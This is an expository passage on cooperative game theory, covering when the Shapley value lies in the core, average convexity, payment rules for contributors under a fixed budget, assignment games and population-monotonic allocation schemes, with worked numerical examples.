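To prove this, suppose that some division x is in the core. Each player receives at least their individual worth, so the individual worths sum to at most v(N). But in a submodular game, coalitions with no common member never gain by merging, so for any coalition S

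v(N) ≤ v(S) + v(N\S) ≤ the sum of all the individual worths.

All three amounts must therefore be equal. Since neither v(S) nor v(N\S) can exceed the sum of its members' individual worths, v(S) must equal that sum for its members. This holds for every S, so the game is additive.

In a game where each newcomer adds less than the last, players have no reason to form the full group because their gains shrink when they work together, but this is not a flaw in the Shapley value.

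Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, studies teams of AI agents with overlapping skills. The worth of a team is the value of its work minus the cost of running its members. If the skills overlap, a second agent that checks for errors adds less than the first, and Eslami assumes that the whole game is submodular. The paper proves the reversed bound for a single agent:

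v(N) − v(N\i) ≤ φ_i ≤ v(i).

What the agent adds to any partial team lies between the same two limits, so its marginal contribution to a team can differ from its Shapley value by at most the distance between those limits, v(i) − [v(N) − v(N\i)]. Suppose either of two checkers alone would save 10, and both together would save 11. Each has a Shapley value of 5.5, but adds 10 when working alone and 1 when joining the other. The distance between the limits is 9, so what a checker adds at one moment may be a poor guide to its Shapley value. The distance is small for an agent with a skill that no other agent has, and a system could then skip estimating the Shapley value. As Eslami points out, this does not ensure that a system which adds agents by their marginal contributions will choose the best team.

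Eslami also observes that Shapley's theorem about the core does not apply to these teams, and leaves open whether their core can be non-empty. The proof above shows that, if a team with no agents is worth 0, the core is empty unless every team's worth is the sum of its agents' individual worths.

### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

An empty core matters less if a coalition cannot earn its worth by leaving. A video platform may value a group of creators at v(S), but the creators could not necessarily earn v(S) without the platform. They only decide whether the payment offered covers their costs.

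*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for a platform with a budget B and a submodular value function v that never falls when someone joins. Each contributor i has a private cost c_i and chooses whether to take part. The platform sees who takes part but does not know the costs, so its payments can depend only on the set S of participants.

Two payment rules are natural. The Shapley rule calculates the Shapley value of the subgame on the participants and divides the whole budget in proportion. The marginal-contribution rule pays each participant

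B × [v(S) − v(S\i)] / v(S).

In a submodular game, unlike a supermodular one, the final marginal contributions sum to at most v(S), so the marginal-contribution rule never exceeds the budget and may leave some of it unspent. The bound also reverses, so the Shapley rule pays each participant at least as much as the marginal-contribution rule does.

The Shapley rule's more generous payment to those already taking part does not ensure that participation ever settles down. A pure equilibrium is a set of participants in which nobody would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a family of four-person examples in which the Shapley rule has no pure equilibrium.

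One of these examples, rescaled to whole numbers, has a budget of 60. Contributors 1 to 4 have costs of 15, 10, 12 and 20, and their individual values to the platform are 20, 17, 48 and 41. Some of their work overlaps, so the platform loses 2 of the combined value if 1 and 2 both take part, 5 for 2 and 3, 10 for 2 and 4, and 31 for 3 and 4. The Shapley value splits each loss equally between the two contributors involved. If 1 and 3 are taking part, the following changes occur.

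| Participants | Next change | Payment to that contributor when taking part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 joins | 10.4 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 leaves | 14.6 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | 4 joins | 20.5 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 leaves | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | 1 joins | 15.4 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 leaves | 19.6 | 20 |

After the last change, contributors 1 and 3 are taking part again, so the cycle can repeat. None of the other ten possible sets is stable either. Contributor 3 would gain by joining any set without 3, and contributor 1 would join if 3 were alone and leave if all four took part.

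Dividing by v(S), the total value of the participants' work, causes the trouble. The Shapley value itself behaves regularly as people join, but each arrival also changes v(S), and the payment depends on both. The margins here are small, so even slight changes in a contributor's share reverse the decision.

The marginal-contribution rule always has a pure equilibrium, provided that every cost is less than the budget. To see why, define the score of a set S as

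v(S) × the product of (1 − c_i/B) over all i in S.

An outsider i gains by joining if B[v(S∪i) − v(S)]/v(S∪i) is greater than c_i. Rearranging gives (1 − c_i/B) v(S∪i) > v(S), which holds exactly when adding i raises the score. Likewise, a participant gains by leaving exactly when leaving raises the score. (If the participants have no value, leaving only saves them their costs.) There are finitely many sets, so the score cannot rise forever and the changes must stop.

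In the four-person example, they stop when either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3 take part, which gives the platform a value of 68 or 60. If the platform knew the costs, it could afford all four contributors, who cost 57 in total, and obtain 78.

How much can the platform lose in general by not knowing the costs? Let λ be the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget, so λ is small if no one contributor could use up much of it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the best value the platform could have bought is at most

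(2 − λ)/(1 − λ)

times the value at any pure equilibrium of the marginal-contribution rule. In the example, λ is 1/3 and the limit is 2.5, well above the actual ratios of 1.15 and 1.3. If no contributor costs more than 1% of the budget, the limit is about 2.01.

The proof starts with a player i outside an equilibrium set S. Let x_i be c_i/B. Since i would not profit by joining, i would add at most x_i/(1 − x_i) times v(S), which is at most x_i/(1 − λ) times v(S). Now let T be the best set the budget could cover. By submodularity, adding all the missing members of T to S raises the value by no more than the sum of what each would add separately. Their costs total at most B, so their x_i sum to at most 1, and together they add at most v(S)/(1 − λ). The value of T is therefore at most v(S) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)], which is the stated limit.

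The same argument applies to any pure equilibrium under the Shapley rule, if one exists, because anyone who declines a Shapley payment would also decline the marginal-contribution payment, which is no larger.

No rule that is fixed in advance, uses no randomness and ignores costs can guarantee a ratio below 2 at its pure equilibria. To see why for rules that treat identical contributors alike, suppose 200 contributors each add 1. Of these, 100 have no costs, and each of the others has a cost slightly above 1/101 of the budget. If the first 100 take part and one more joins, the rule pays all 101 equally because it ignores costs, so each receives at most 1/101 of the budget. The newcomer would lose money, as would any of the other 99 who joined instead. The platform therefore obtains 100, although its budget could cover the costs of all 200. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to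 rules that treat identical contributors differently.

An equilibrium may still be hard to reach. Even under the marginal-contribution rule, the number of profitable changes before participation settles can grow exponentially with the number of contributors. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also consider contributors who learn from experience and who, on average, would have done no better by always taking part or always staying out. Under both rules, if λ is below 1/2, the best affordable value is then at most 2/(1 − 2λ) times the average value the platform obtains.

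For a platform with many small contributors, the Shapley rule's lack of a pure equilibrium thus affects stability more than efficiency. The choice of rule matters in practice because, as Anagnostides and colleagues note, Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, pays publishers according to estimates of their Shapley values.

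## How much weaker than supermodularity can the condition be?

The Shapley value is in the core of every supermodular game, and also of many games that are not supermodular. Superadditivity is too weak to ensure this. In a superadditive game, the Shapley value gives each player at least their own worth, but it may give a larger coalition less than its worth. Several conditions lie between superadditivity and supermodularity, and for three players a single inequality determines exactly when the Shapley value is in the core.

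As before, any condition that secures the lower limit for every coalition also secures the upper one, because the payments sum to v(N).

### Why superadditivity is not enough

In a superadditive game, player i and a coalition S without i never lose by merging, so v(S∪i) − v(S) ≥ v(i). Player i therefore adds at least v(i) in every order of joining, and the Shapley value, which is the average of these contributions, is also at least v(i). Game theorists call a division individually rational if it gives every player i at least v(i).

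The guarantee does not extend any further. Suppose player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, a matching pair is worth 1, and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. This is Strass's game in which player 1 needs a partner.

| Coalition | Worth | Shapley payment | Final marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
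| 13 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 23 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Player 2 receives 1/6, although the group would lose nothing if player 2 left. This 1/6 comes from the order 1, 2, 3, in which player 2 completes the pair with player 1 before player 3 arrives. Players 1 and 3 could make 1 by themselves, but together they receive only 5/6.

With one left glove and m right gloves, the owner of the left glove receives m/(m + 1) and each of the others receives 1/[m(m + 1)]. The owners of the left glove and any one right glove together receive (m − 1)/[m(m + 1)] less than 1. This shortfall is 1/6 for two or three right gloves and then shrinks towards zero as m grows. Hoffmann and Sudhölter note in *The Shapley Value of Exact Assignment Games* that whenever the numbers of left and right gloves differ, the core contains a single division, which differs from the Shapley value.

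Superadditivity does not guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core. The Shapley value is always in the core when no coalition has a negative dividend, but a coalition can have a negative dividend even if merging disjoint coalitions never lowers their total worth.

The mistake is in the claim about dividends. In the glove market, the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have a dividend of 1, so the full group has a dividend of 1 − 2 = −1. The pair {1, 2} receives its own dividend of 1, half of the dividend of {1, 3} and two thirds of the −1, for a total of 5/6. Superadditivity restricts only certain sums of dividends. For instance, when player 1 joins players 2 and 3, the gain is the sum of all three dividends, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive despite the negative dividend.

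With three players, the shortfall is limited. Dragan's *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues* considers divisions that give every coalition at least some fraction of its worth. If single players make nothing, all three players together make 1, and the worths of the three pairs sum to M, then the Shapley value gives a pair worth w a total of (4 + 3w − M)/6. In a superadditive game, w is at most 1 and M is at most 3, so every pair receives at least two thirds of its worth. If the core is also non-empty, M is at most 2 and the fraction is at least 5/6. The glove market is therefore one of the worst cases among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core.

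### Average convexity

To find a better condition, we can compare what the members of S receive in the whole game with what they would receive in the subgame on S. Let

q(T) = (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n!.

This is the probability that the members of T arrive before everyone else, with a particular member i arriving last among them. Adding up the Shapley payments to the members of S gives

φ(S) = Σ q(T) × Σ [v(T) − v(T\i)],

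where the outer sum runs over all coalitions T and the inner one over the members i of S∩T.

Now suppose that outsiders contributed nothing, so that each coalition T were worth only v(S∩T). By Shapley's efficiency axiom, the members of S would receive v(S) between them. Writing out that total in the same way and subtracting it gives

φ(S) − v(S) = Σ q(T) × Σ { [v(T) − v(T\i)] − [v(S∩T) − v((S∩T)\i)] }.

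Each expression in curly brackets is what player i adds to T\i minus what i adds to the members of S in T\i. In a supermodular game, none of these differences is negative, so φ(S) ≥ v(S). But the inequality would still hold if some differences were negative, as long as their sum for each T was non-negative.

That is average convexity. A game is average convex if, whenever T contains A,

Σ [v(T) − v(T\i)] ≥ Σ [v(A) − v(A\i)], with both sums running over the members i of A.

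If we take A to be S∩T, the inner sum in the identity is non-negative for every T, so φ(S) ≥ v(S). *The Shapley value and average convex games* (Iñarra and Usategui, 1993) introduced the condition under this name. *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility* (Sprumont, 1990) had independently introduced it as quasiconvexity.

Supermodularity and average convexity can both be defined using the gain from merging two disjoint coalitions A and B, g(A, B) = v(A∪B) − v(A) − v(B). In a supermodular game, removing a member of B never raises this gain. In an average convex game, removing a particular member may raise it, but the average change over all members of B is never positive. Superadditivity means that the gain is never negative, which follows by induction on the size of B. The gain is zero when B is empty, and for any larger B it is at least the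 average of the gains with one member of B removed, which are already known to be non-negative.

Iñarra and Usategui's example is Cobb–Douglas production, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs. Suppose there are two workers and two landowners with one plot each, and x workers on y plots produce (xy)^(3/4). One worker on one plot produces 1, any three of the four people produce about 1.68, and all four produce about 2.83. The game is not supermodular, because the first worker on a single plot adds 1 and the second adds only about 0.68.

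The game is average convex, however. Take one worker and one landowner. When only these two are present, each would reduce output by 1 by leaving, for a total of 2. If the second worker joins, the first worker's departure lowers output by only 0.68, but the landowner's lowers it by 1.68, for a total of 2.36. With all four present, each departure lowers output by about 1.15, and the total for the original two is 2.29. The total for the pair therefore never falls below 2. The comparison also holds for coalitions of three, whose total rises from 3.05 to 3.44 when the fourth person joins.

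The same trade-off explains the earlier example with a continuum of workers and landowners who produce √(xy). Let T contain r times as much labour as S and t times as much land. The members of S then add to T, in total,

½ [√(t/r) + √(r/t)]

times what they add to S. A positive number and its reciprocal always sum to at least 2, so this factor is at least 1. The game is therefore average convex in the limit of tiny players, although it has constant returns and a smooth game with constant returns can be supermodular only if it is additive.

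### A condition that is necessary and sufficient

The identity also gives an exact test. The Shapley value is in the core if and only if, for every S,

Σ q(T) × Σ { [v(T) − v(T\i)] − [v(S∩T) − v((S∩T)\i)] } ≥ 0.

Izawa and Takahashi (1998) established this condition in *The Coalitional Rationality of the Shapley Value*. It is the last in a sequence of properties, each of which allows more of the negative differences to be offset than the one before.

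| Property | What must be non-negative |
|---|---|
| Supermodularity | The difference for each player i in each coalition T |
| Average convexity | The sum over players for each coalition T |
| Shapley value in the core | The weighted sum over all coalitions T |

In the glove market, let S be players 1 and 2. When T is {1, 3}, the sum over players is 1, because player 1 adds 1 to player 3 and would add nothing alone. When T is the full group, the sum is −1, because player 2 adds nothing to players 1 and 3 but would add 1 to player 1. These two coalitions have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, and the sums for all other coalitions are zero. The weighted total is 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6, so the Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 together 1/6 less than the pair's worth.

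That agreement also shows the weakness of the test. Its left side is φ(S) − v(S) written out, so checking the inequality means calculating the Shapley payment to S and comparing it with v(S). The test doesn't identify any feature of a market or production process that would make the inequality true. A sufficient condition such as average convexity is more useful for that purpose, even though it excludes some games that pass the test.

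Iñarra and Usategui found another exact condition, which is a little easier to interpret. *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) presents it alongside Izawa and Takahashi's. For each coalition T, the condition uses the gain from combining the members of T who are in S with those who are not, v(T) − v(T∩S) − v(T\S). This gain has a positive weight if members of S make up a larger fraction of T than of the players outside T, and a negative weight if the fraction is smaller. The weight is also positive when T is the full group. The weighted sum of these gains is again φ(S) − v(S).

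So S benefits from gains made in coalitions where its members are over-represented and suffers from gains made where they are under-represented. In the glove market, when S consists of players 1 and 2, only the coalition of players 1 and 3 matters. They gain 1 by working together. S makes up half of that coalition, but the only player outside it, player 2, also belongs to S. S is therefore under-represented, and the gain has weight −1/6, which accounts for the whole shortfall.

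### The exact boundary for three players

With three players, the condition becomes short enough to be useful. Rescale a superadditive game so that single players make 0 and the full group makes 1, and number the players so that v(12) = a, v(13) = b and v(23) = c, with a ≤ b ≤ c. Dehez and Pacini proved that the Shapley value is in the core if and only if

c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4.

The proof starts from the payment to player 1, who is outside the most productive pair, {2, 3}. Player 1 adds 0 when arriving first, a or b with equal probability when arriving second, and 1 − c when arriving last, so the payment is [(a + b)/2 + (1 − c)]/3. The pair {2, 3} receives at least its worth exactly when this payment is at most 1 − c, and rearranging gives the condition. The corresponding condition for a pair worth w is 3w ≤ 4 − (a + b + c). This is hardest to satisfy for the largest w, so if the most productive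 pair has no reason to leave, no other pair does either.

For average convexity, the most demanding comparison is again the one for players 2 and 3. Their separate departures reduce the worth by a total of 2c when the coalition contains only the two of them, and by (1 − b) + (1 − a) when it is the full group. The first total must not exceed the second, so c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/2.

The next table compares the conditions. It includes the games with a = 0 and b = 0.5, in which players 1 and 2 make nothing together and players 1 and 3 make half of the total. It also includes the symmetric games in which all pairs have the same worth.

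| Property | Condition | If a = 0 and b = 0.5 | If a = b = c | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular | b + c ≤ 1 | c ≤ 0.5 | c ≤ 1/2 | 30% |
| Average convex | c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/2 | c ≤ 0.75 | c ≤ 1/2 | 40% |
| Shapley value in the core | c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4 | c ≤ 0.875 | c ≤ 2/3 | 64% |
| Core non-empty | a + b + c ≤ 2 | c ≤ 1 | c ≤ 2/3 | 100% |

When a = 0 and b = 0.5, each weaker property holds for a wider range of c. At c = 0.7, the game is not supermodular, because player 2 adds 0.7 to player 3 but only 0.5 to players 1 and 3. It is still average convex, because player 3 adds 0.7 to player 2 and 1 to players 1 and 2, and this increase of 0.3 exceeds player 2's decrease of 0.2. At c = 0.9, the core is non-empty but no longer contains the Shapley value, because the Shapley value gives player 1 about 0.117, more than the 0.1 that the group would lose without player 1.

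In the symmetric games, and in any game of any number of players where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, average convexity is no weaker than supermodularity. All members of a coalition make the same marginal contribution, so a fall in one player's contribution cannot be offset by a rise in another's. The Shapley value then gives everyone an equal share and is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. Average convexity therefore helps only when the players have different roles, as workers and landowners do.

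The conditions also limit how negative the full group's dividend can be. If the pairs have dividends of a, b and c, the full group's dividend can be as low as −a under supermodularity, −(a + b)/2 under average convexity, −3(a + b)/4 if the Shapley value is in the core, and −(a + b) under superadditivity. The argument about dividends fails in this last case.

If no pair makes more than two thirds of the total, then (a + b)/4 is at most 1/3, so the condition for the Shapley value holds.

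The last column shows shares of the superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core. The calculation by Dehez and Pacini that gave 30% and 64% also gives 40% for average convexity. An earlier simulation by Fukiharu put the share with the Shapley value in the core between 60% and 65%. About 47% of the games whose Shapley value is in the core are supermodular, so checking only for supermodularity misses more than half of them.

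These percentages depend strongly on the assumption that all pair worths are equally likely. If all pairs instead had the same worth c, with all values of c up to 2/3 equally likely, the Shapley value would be in the core of every game with a non-empty core, and three quarters of those games would be supermodular. The inequalities are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Unequal weights

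A sufficient condition for the ordinary Shapley value need not work for a weighted one. Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, adapt average convexity by multiplying each player's contributions by the player's weight w_i. The condition becomes

Σ w_i [v(T) − v(T\i)] ≥ Σ w_i [v(A) − v(A\i)],

again summed over the members i of A, for every A inside T. If it holds, the weighted Shapley value with those weights is in the core.

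Their proof uses induction on the number of players and considers who joins last. If a player outside S joins last, the members of S have already been paid in a smaller game, where by induction they receive at least v(S) on average. If a member i of S joins last, the other members have received at least v(S\i) on average, again by induction, and i receives v(N) − v(N\i). Each player i is last with probability proportional to w_i, so the condition with A = S and T = N ensures that S also receives at least v(S) on average when one of its members joins last.

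The game with a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.75 is only just average convex, and it fails the weighted condition when player 2 has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1. In the full group, player 2 adds 0.5, compared with 0.75 when joining player 3 alone, and player 3 adds 1, compared with 0.75 when joining player 2 alone. These differences cancel when the weights are equal, but here player 2's counts eight times as much. The weighted payments of 0.225, 0.467 and 0.308 are still in the core. Players 2 and 3, for example, receive 0.775 together, more than the 0.75 they could make on their own. Skoda and Venel use this game, with the worths doubled and the players renumbered, to show that their condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

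If the condition holds for all positive weights, the game is supermodular. When the weights of all players except some i in A shrink towards zero, only i's contributions remain in the limit, and the inequality becomes v(T) − v(T\i) ≥ v(A) − v(A\i). Average convexity can be weaker than supermodularity only because it fixes the weights, and so fixes the rate at which a rise in one player's contribution offsets a fall in another's.

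Average convexity is also lost more easily than supermodularity when players can cooperate only through a network of links, so that a coalition is worth the sum of what its connected parts can make. Skoda and Venel report two earlier results about which networks preserve each property in every game. A network preserves supermodularity if the members of every cycle are all linked to one another, which includes any network without cycles. It preserves average convexity only if each connected part is either completely linked or a star, with one player in the middle. For example, a line of four players preserves supermodularity in every game, but not average convexity.

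### The cone of games with a stable Shapley value

Abe and Nakada describe how to build every game whose Shapley value is in the core, rather than how to test a given game.

The games in which every coalition's Shapley payments total at least its worth form a cone, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. When two games are added, each coalition's worths in the two games add up, and so do its Shapley payments, by additivity. So if every coalition receives at least its worth in two separate projects, it also does when the players divide the proceeds of both together.

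Let u(S) = v(S) − φ(S), the worth of coalition S minus its members' total Shapley payments. The game u gives every player a Shapley value of zero, so u(N) = 0. The Shapley value of v is in the core exactly when u(S) is never positive. The remaining step is to find the building blocks, which are the games with these properties whose positive multiples and sums produce all the others.

There are five such games with three players. Each row below lists the coalitions that are worth −1 in one of these games, and all other coalitions in that game are worth 0.

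| Basic game | Coalitions worth −1 |
|---|---|
| A | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| B | {1} and {2, 3} |
| C | {2} and {1, 3} |
| D | {3} and {1, 2} |
| E | {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

The running example, with payments of 15, 21 and 24, is the additive game in which the players' individual worths equal those payments, plus 15 times game B, 21 times game C and 24 times game D. Player 1 and the pair {2, 3}, for example, each receive 15 more than their worth. If the full group makes 72 instead of 60, the payments are 19, 25 and 28. The decomposition then contains 19 times game B, 25 times game C and 28 times game D, plus 4 times game E, because each pair's surplus is now 4 larger than the surplus of the player outside it.

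The five rows are also the minimal balanced collections. A collection of coalitions is balanced if one can give each coalition a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. It is minimal if it contains no smaller balanced collection. The argument that the hospital game has an empty core used the last row, with a weight of 1/2 on each pair. A game has a non-empty core if and only if, for every minimal balanced collection, the weighted sum of the worths is at most v(N). Abe and Nakada proved that the basic games correspond one to one with these collections for any number of players, although with more players the worths in a basic game are not all equal. There are 41 such collections for four players.

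This result describes the class completely, but it does not provide a quicker test, because decomposing a game requires knowing its Shapley value, and one could then compare the payments with the worths directly. The result is more useful for constructing examples, and the same method applies to other additive payment rules. Supermodular games also form a cone, but in the published version of their article, Abe and Nakada (2023) describe finding its building blocks as an open problem.

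### Exact games and assignment games

Supermodularity implies exactness, which means that for each coalition, some core division gives it exactly its worth. With three players the converse also holds, so replacing supermodularity with exactness would not weaken the condition. In the rescaled game, exactness requires a core division that gives player 3 nothing. That division must give players 1 and 2 at least b and c out of a total of 1, so b + c ≤ 1.

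With more players, an exact game need not be supermodular, and its Shapley value can fall outside the core. Hoffmann and Sudhölter give a five-player example, which can be pictured as making a product that needs one unit of each of three materials.

| Player | Material X | Material Y | Material Z | Shapley payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 36/60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 36/60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 41/60 |
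| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 41/60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26/60 |

The five players together have three units of each material, enough to make three units of the product. Giving each player 1 for every unit of X they own divides the total of 3 and gives every coalition at least its worth, since no coalition can make more units than it has of X. The same is true of Y and Z. A coalition can make as many units as it has of its scarcest material, so the division based on that material gives it exactly its worth, and the game is therefore exact. Players 2, 3 and 4 together have two units of each material and could make 2 units without the others, but the Shapley value gives them a total of only 118/60.

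Hoffmann and Sudhölter proved that the Shapley value of every exact assignment game is in its core. Assignment games, which Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced, are markets in which each buyer can trade with one seller. Each buyer-seller pair has a given worth, and a coalition's worth is the largest total it can make by pairing up its members. Some condition beyond being an assignment game is necessary, because the glove market is an assignment game and its Shapley value is not in its core.

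To see what exactness means here, number the traders so that the best overall matching pairs buyer 1 with seller 1, buyer 2 with seller 2, and so on. If the numbers of buyers and sellers differ, add traders who contribute nothing. Let a_ij be the worth of buyer i and seller j. Solymosi and Raghavan showed in 2001 that the game is exact when two conditions hold for all i, j and k:

- a_ii is at least as large as a_ij and a_ji, so no trader could make more with someone else's partner than that partner's own couple makes, or more than the trader's own couple makes.
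- a_ii + a_jk ≥ a_ik + a_ji, so reuniting couple i never lowers the total, even if the partners they leave have to trade with each other.

Together these conditions mean that any coalition can earn as much as possible by first matching all the couples it contains and then matching whoever is left. Hoffmann and Sudhölter use this to show that each couple receives exactly its worth, a_ii. For every coalition buyer i might join, they find a corresponding coalition for seller i, with the same weight in the Shapley formula, so that the two contributions sum to a_ii. Kar and colleagues' condition allowed a similar pairing of contributions. With a longer argument, Hoffmann and Sudhölter show that any buyer and seller who are not a couple also receive at least what they could make together, which is all that the core of an assignment game requires beyond non-negative payments that sum to v(N).

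The condition on reuniting couples matters. Hoffmann and Sudhölter give the following example, in which the best matching is along the diagonal.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Buyer 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

No entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its row or column. But if buyer 1 trades with seller 3 and buyer 2 with seller 1, they make 8 + 4 = 12, which is more than the 8 + 1 = 9 they would make if buyer 1 traded with seller 1 and buyer 2 with seller 3, so the game is not exact. Buyer 2 and seller 2 together receive 3.9 under the Shapley value, although they could make 4 by trading with each other. An example of this kind needs at least six traders.

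The game in which each flight needs one pilot and one navigator is an exact assignment game when there are equal numbers of both. With two of each, everyone receives 1/2, so any pilot and navigator together receive the 1 that they could earn on their own. But the game is not average convex. In a coalition of one pilot and one navigator, removing either person reduces the coalition's worth by 1, for a total of 2. After a second navigator joins, removing the pilot still reduces the worth by 1, but removing the first navigator does not reduce it, so the total falls to 1.

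Hoffmann and Sudhölter point out that this is typical. Iñarra and Usategui defined a broader class, the partially average convex games, whose Shapley value is always in the core. With three or more couples, an exact assignment game belongs even to this broader class only if it is supermodular. That happens only when nobody could create any value with another trader's partner. In these markets, the Shapley value is in the core because of how the couples fit together, which comparing average contributions one coalition at a time does not show.

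## Do the guarantees hold while the group is still forming?

Shapley's core theorem applies once every player has joined. While the group is still growing, existing members may worry that a newcomer will reduce their payments, and newcomers must decide whether to join now or later. In a supermodular game, recalculating the Shapley value as the group grows never reduces an existing member's payment. Paying players their marginal contributions as they arrive gives the same payments on average over all arrival orders, but it rewards players for waiting.

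### Newcomers never reduce a member's payment

The table gives the Shapley value of each subgame with two or more players in the running example.

| Members | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | – | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 15 | 15 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 21 | 24 |

Players 2 and 3 receive 15 each as a pair, and 21 and 24 once player 1 joins. No existing member's payment can fall when newcomers join. If we remove the newcomers from a random order of all the players, we get a random order of the existing members, with every such order equally likely. Each existing member arrives after the same existing members in both orders, and perhaps after some newcomers too in the full order. By supermodularity, the member adds at least as much in the full order. This holds for every order, so it also holds on average.

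For example, crossing out player 1 from the orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; and 2, 3, 1 leaves the order 2, 3 each time. Player 3 adds 30 in the shortened order, and 48, 48 and 30 in the full ones. The other three orders shorten to 3, 2, in which player 3 adds nothing, compared with 18, 0 and 0 in the full orders. Over all six orders, player 3 adds an average of 15 in the shortened orders and 24 in the full ones.

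When player j joins, player i gains a share of the dividend of every coalition that contains them both. The sum of these shares is the same if i and j are swapped, so each player gains the same amount from the other's arrival. For example, player 1's arrival raises player 2's payment from 15 to 21, and player 2's arrival raises player 1's payment from 9 to 15. The two gains are equal in every game, but they can be negative if the game is not supermodular.

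In a submodular game the inequalities reverse, so when people share costs, nobody's share rises when someone else joins. If only airlines 1 and 2 used the runway in the earlier example, they would pay 3 and 9. Once airline 3 joins, they pay 2 and 5.

### Population-monotonic schemes

In 1990 Sprumont studied population monotonicity for any way of dividing the gains. A population-monotonic scheme gives each member i of each coalition S an amount y_i(S), so that the payments in S sum to v(S) and no member's payment falls when the coalition grows. In a supermodular game, the Shapley values of all the subgames form such a scheme.

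The final division in a population-monotonic scheme is always in the core. Each member of S receives at least as much in the full group as in S, so together they receive

Σ y_i(N) ≥ Σ y_i(S) = v(S), with both sums over the members of S.

The same argument applies at every earlier stage, so each coalition's division is in the core of its own subgame.

Being in the core is a weaker guarantee, because it sets a minimum only for a coalition's total. For example, the marginal vector for the order 1, 2, 3 gives players 2 and 3 a total of 60, twice the 30 they could make without player 1. But player 2 receives only 12 of the 60, less than the 15 that player would get if the pair split their 30 equally.

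Some games have a core but no population-monotonic scheme. In the earlier game with two pilots and two navigators, each flight earns 1 and the Shapley value is in the core. Before the second pilot arrives, the first pilot and the two navigators can fly only one plane, and the only core division of their income gives the pilot the whole 1. A population-monotonic scheme would then have to give that pilot at least 1 in the full group too. The same argument applies to each of the other three people, so the scheme would have to pay out at least 4, but the group earns only 2.

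Sprumont proved more generally that an assignment game with at least two buyers and two sellers has no population-monotonic scheme if every buyer could trade profitably with every seller (restated in Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024, *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games*). By contrast, a three-player game has such a scheme whenever it and all its subgames have non-empty cores.

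Norde and Reijnierse (2000) found necessary and sufficient conditions for a game to have a population-monotonic scheme, using a generalisation of the balanced collections that determine whether a core exists. They also studied games whose worths are all whole numbers, which matter when players are dividing units that cannot be split. Any such game with four players that has a scheme has one in whole numbers, but they give a seven-player game whose schemes all include fractions.

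### Core membership does not ensure rising payments

Even when the Shapley value is in the core, it can give some members less as the group grows. *Population monotonic allocation schemes on externality games* identifies a class of games in which this happens.

Three-player games show how this condition differs from the earlier ones. As before, let single players make 0 and the full group make 1, and let the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} make a ≤ b ≤ c. Player 2 receives c/2 in the pair {2, 3} and (a + c)/6 + (1 − b)/3 in the full group. The second amount is at least as large as the first when

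b + c ≤ 1 + a/2.

This condition also ensures that none of the other payments falls. It is weaker than supermodularity, which requires b + c ≤ 1.

Average convexity, which ensures that the Shapley value is in the core, neither implies this condition nor follows from it. With a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.7, the game is average convex, but player 2's payment falls from 0.35 to about 0.28 when player 1 joins. If every pair is worth 0.6, the game is not average convex, but each member's payment rises from 0.3 to 1/3 when the third player joins. If all pair worths are equally likely, each condition holds in 40% of superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core, but the two sets of games differ.

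A game's Shapley payments may rise along one order of joining and fall along another, so one has to check every order in which the group could form. *Population monotonic path schemes for simple games* (2010) notes that the payments form a population-monotonic scheme exactly when they never fall along any order.

### Encouraging the grand coalition

Andreescu and Šunić ask which payment rules have this property in every supermodular game. They say a rule "encourages the grand coalition" if no player in any supermodular game would receive more in a subgame than in the full group. The Shapley value meets this definition, which they prove with the crossing-out argument above.

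The τ-value meets this condition only in games with up to three players. The counterexample is the earlier four-player game, in which all four players make 6 together and players 1, 2 and 3 make 4. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} each make 2, and {2, 3} makes 1. No player makes anything alone, so the τ-value pays everyone the same fraction of their final marginal contribution.

| | Players 1, 2 and 3 | All four players |
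|---|---|---|
| Total to divide | 4 | 6 |
| Sum of final marginal contributions | 7 | 11 |
| Player 1's final marginal contribution | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1's payment under the τ-value | 12/7, about 1.71 | 18/11, about 1.64 |
| Player 1's payment under the Shapley value | 5/3, about 1.67 | 5/3, about 1.67 |

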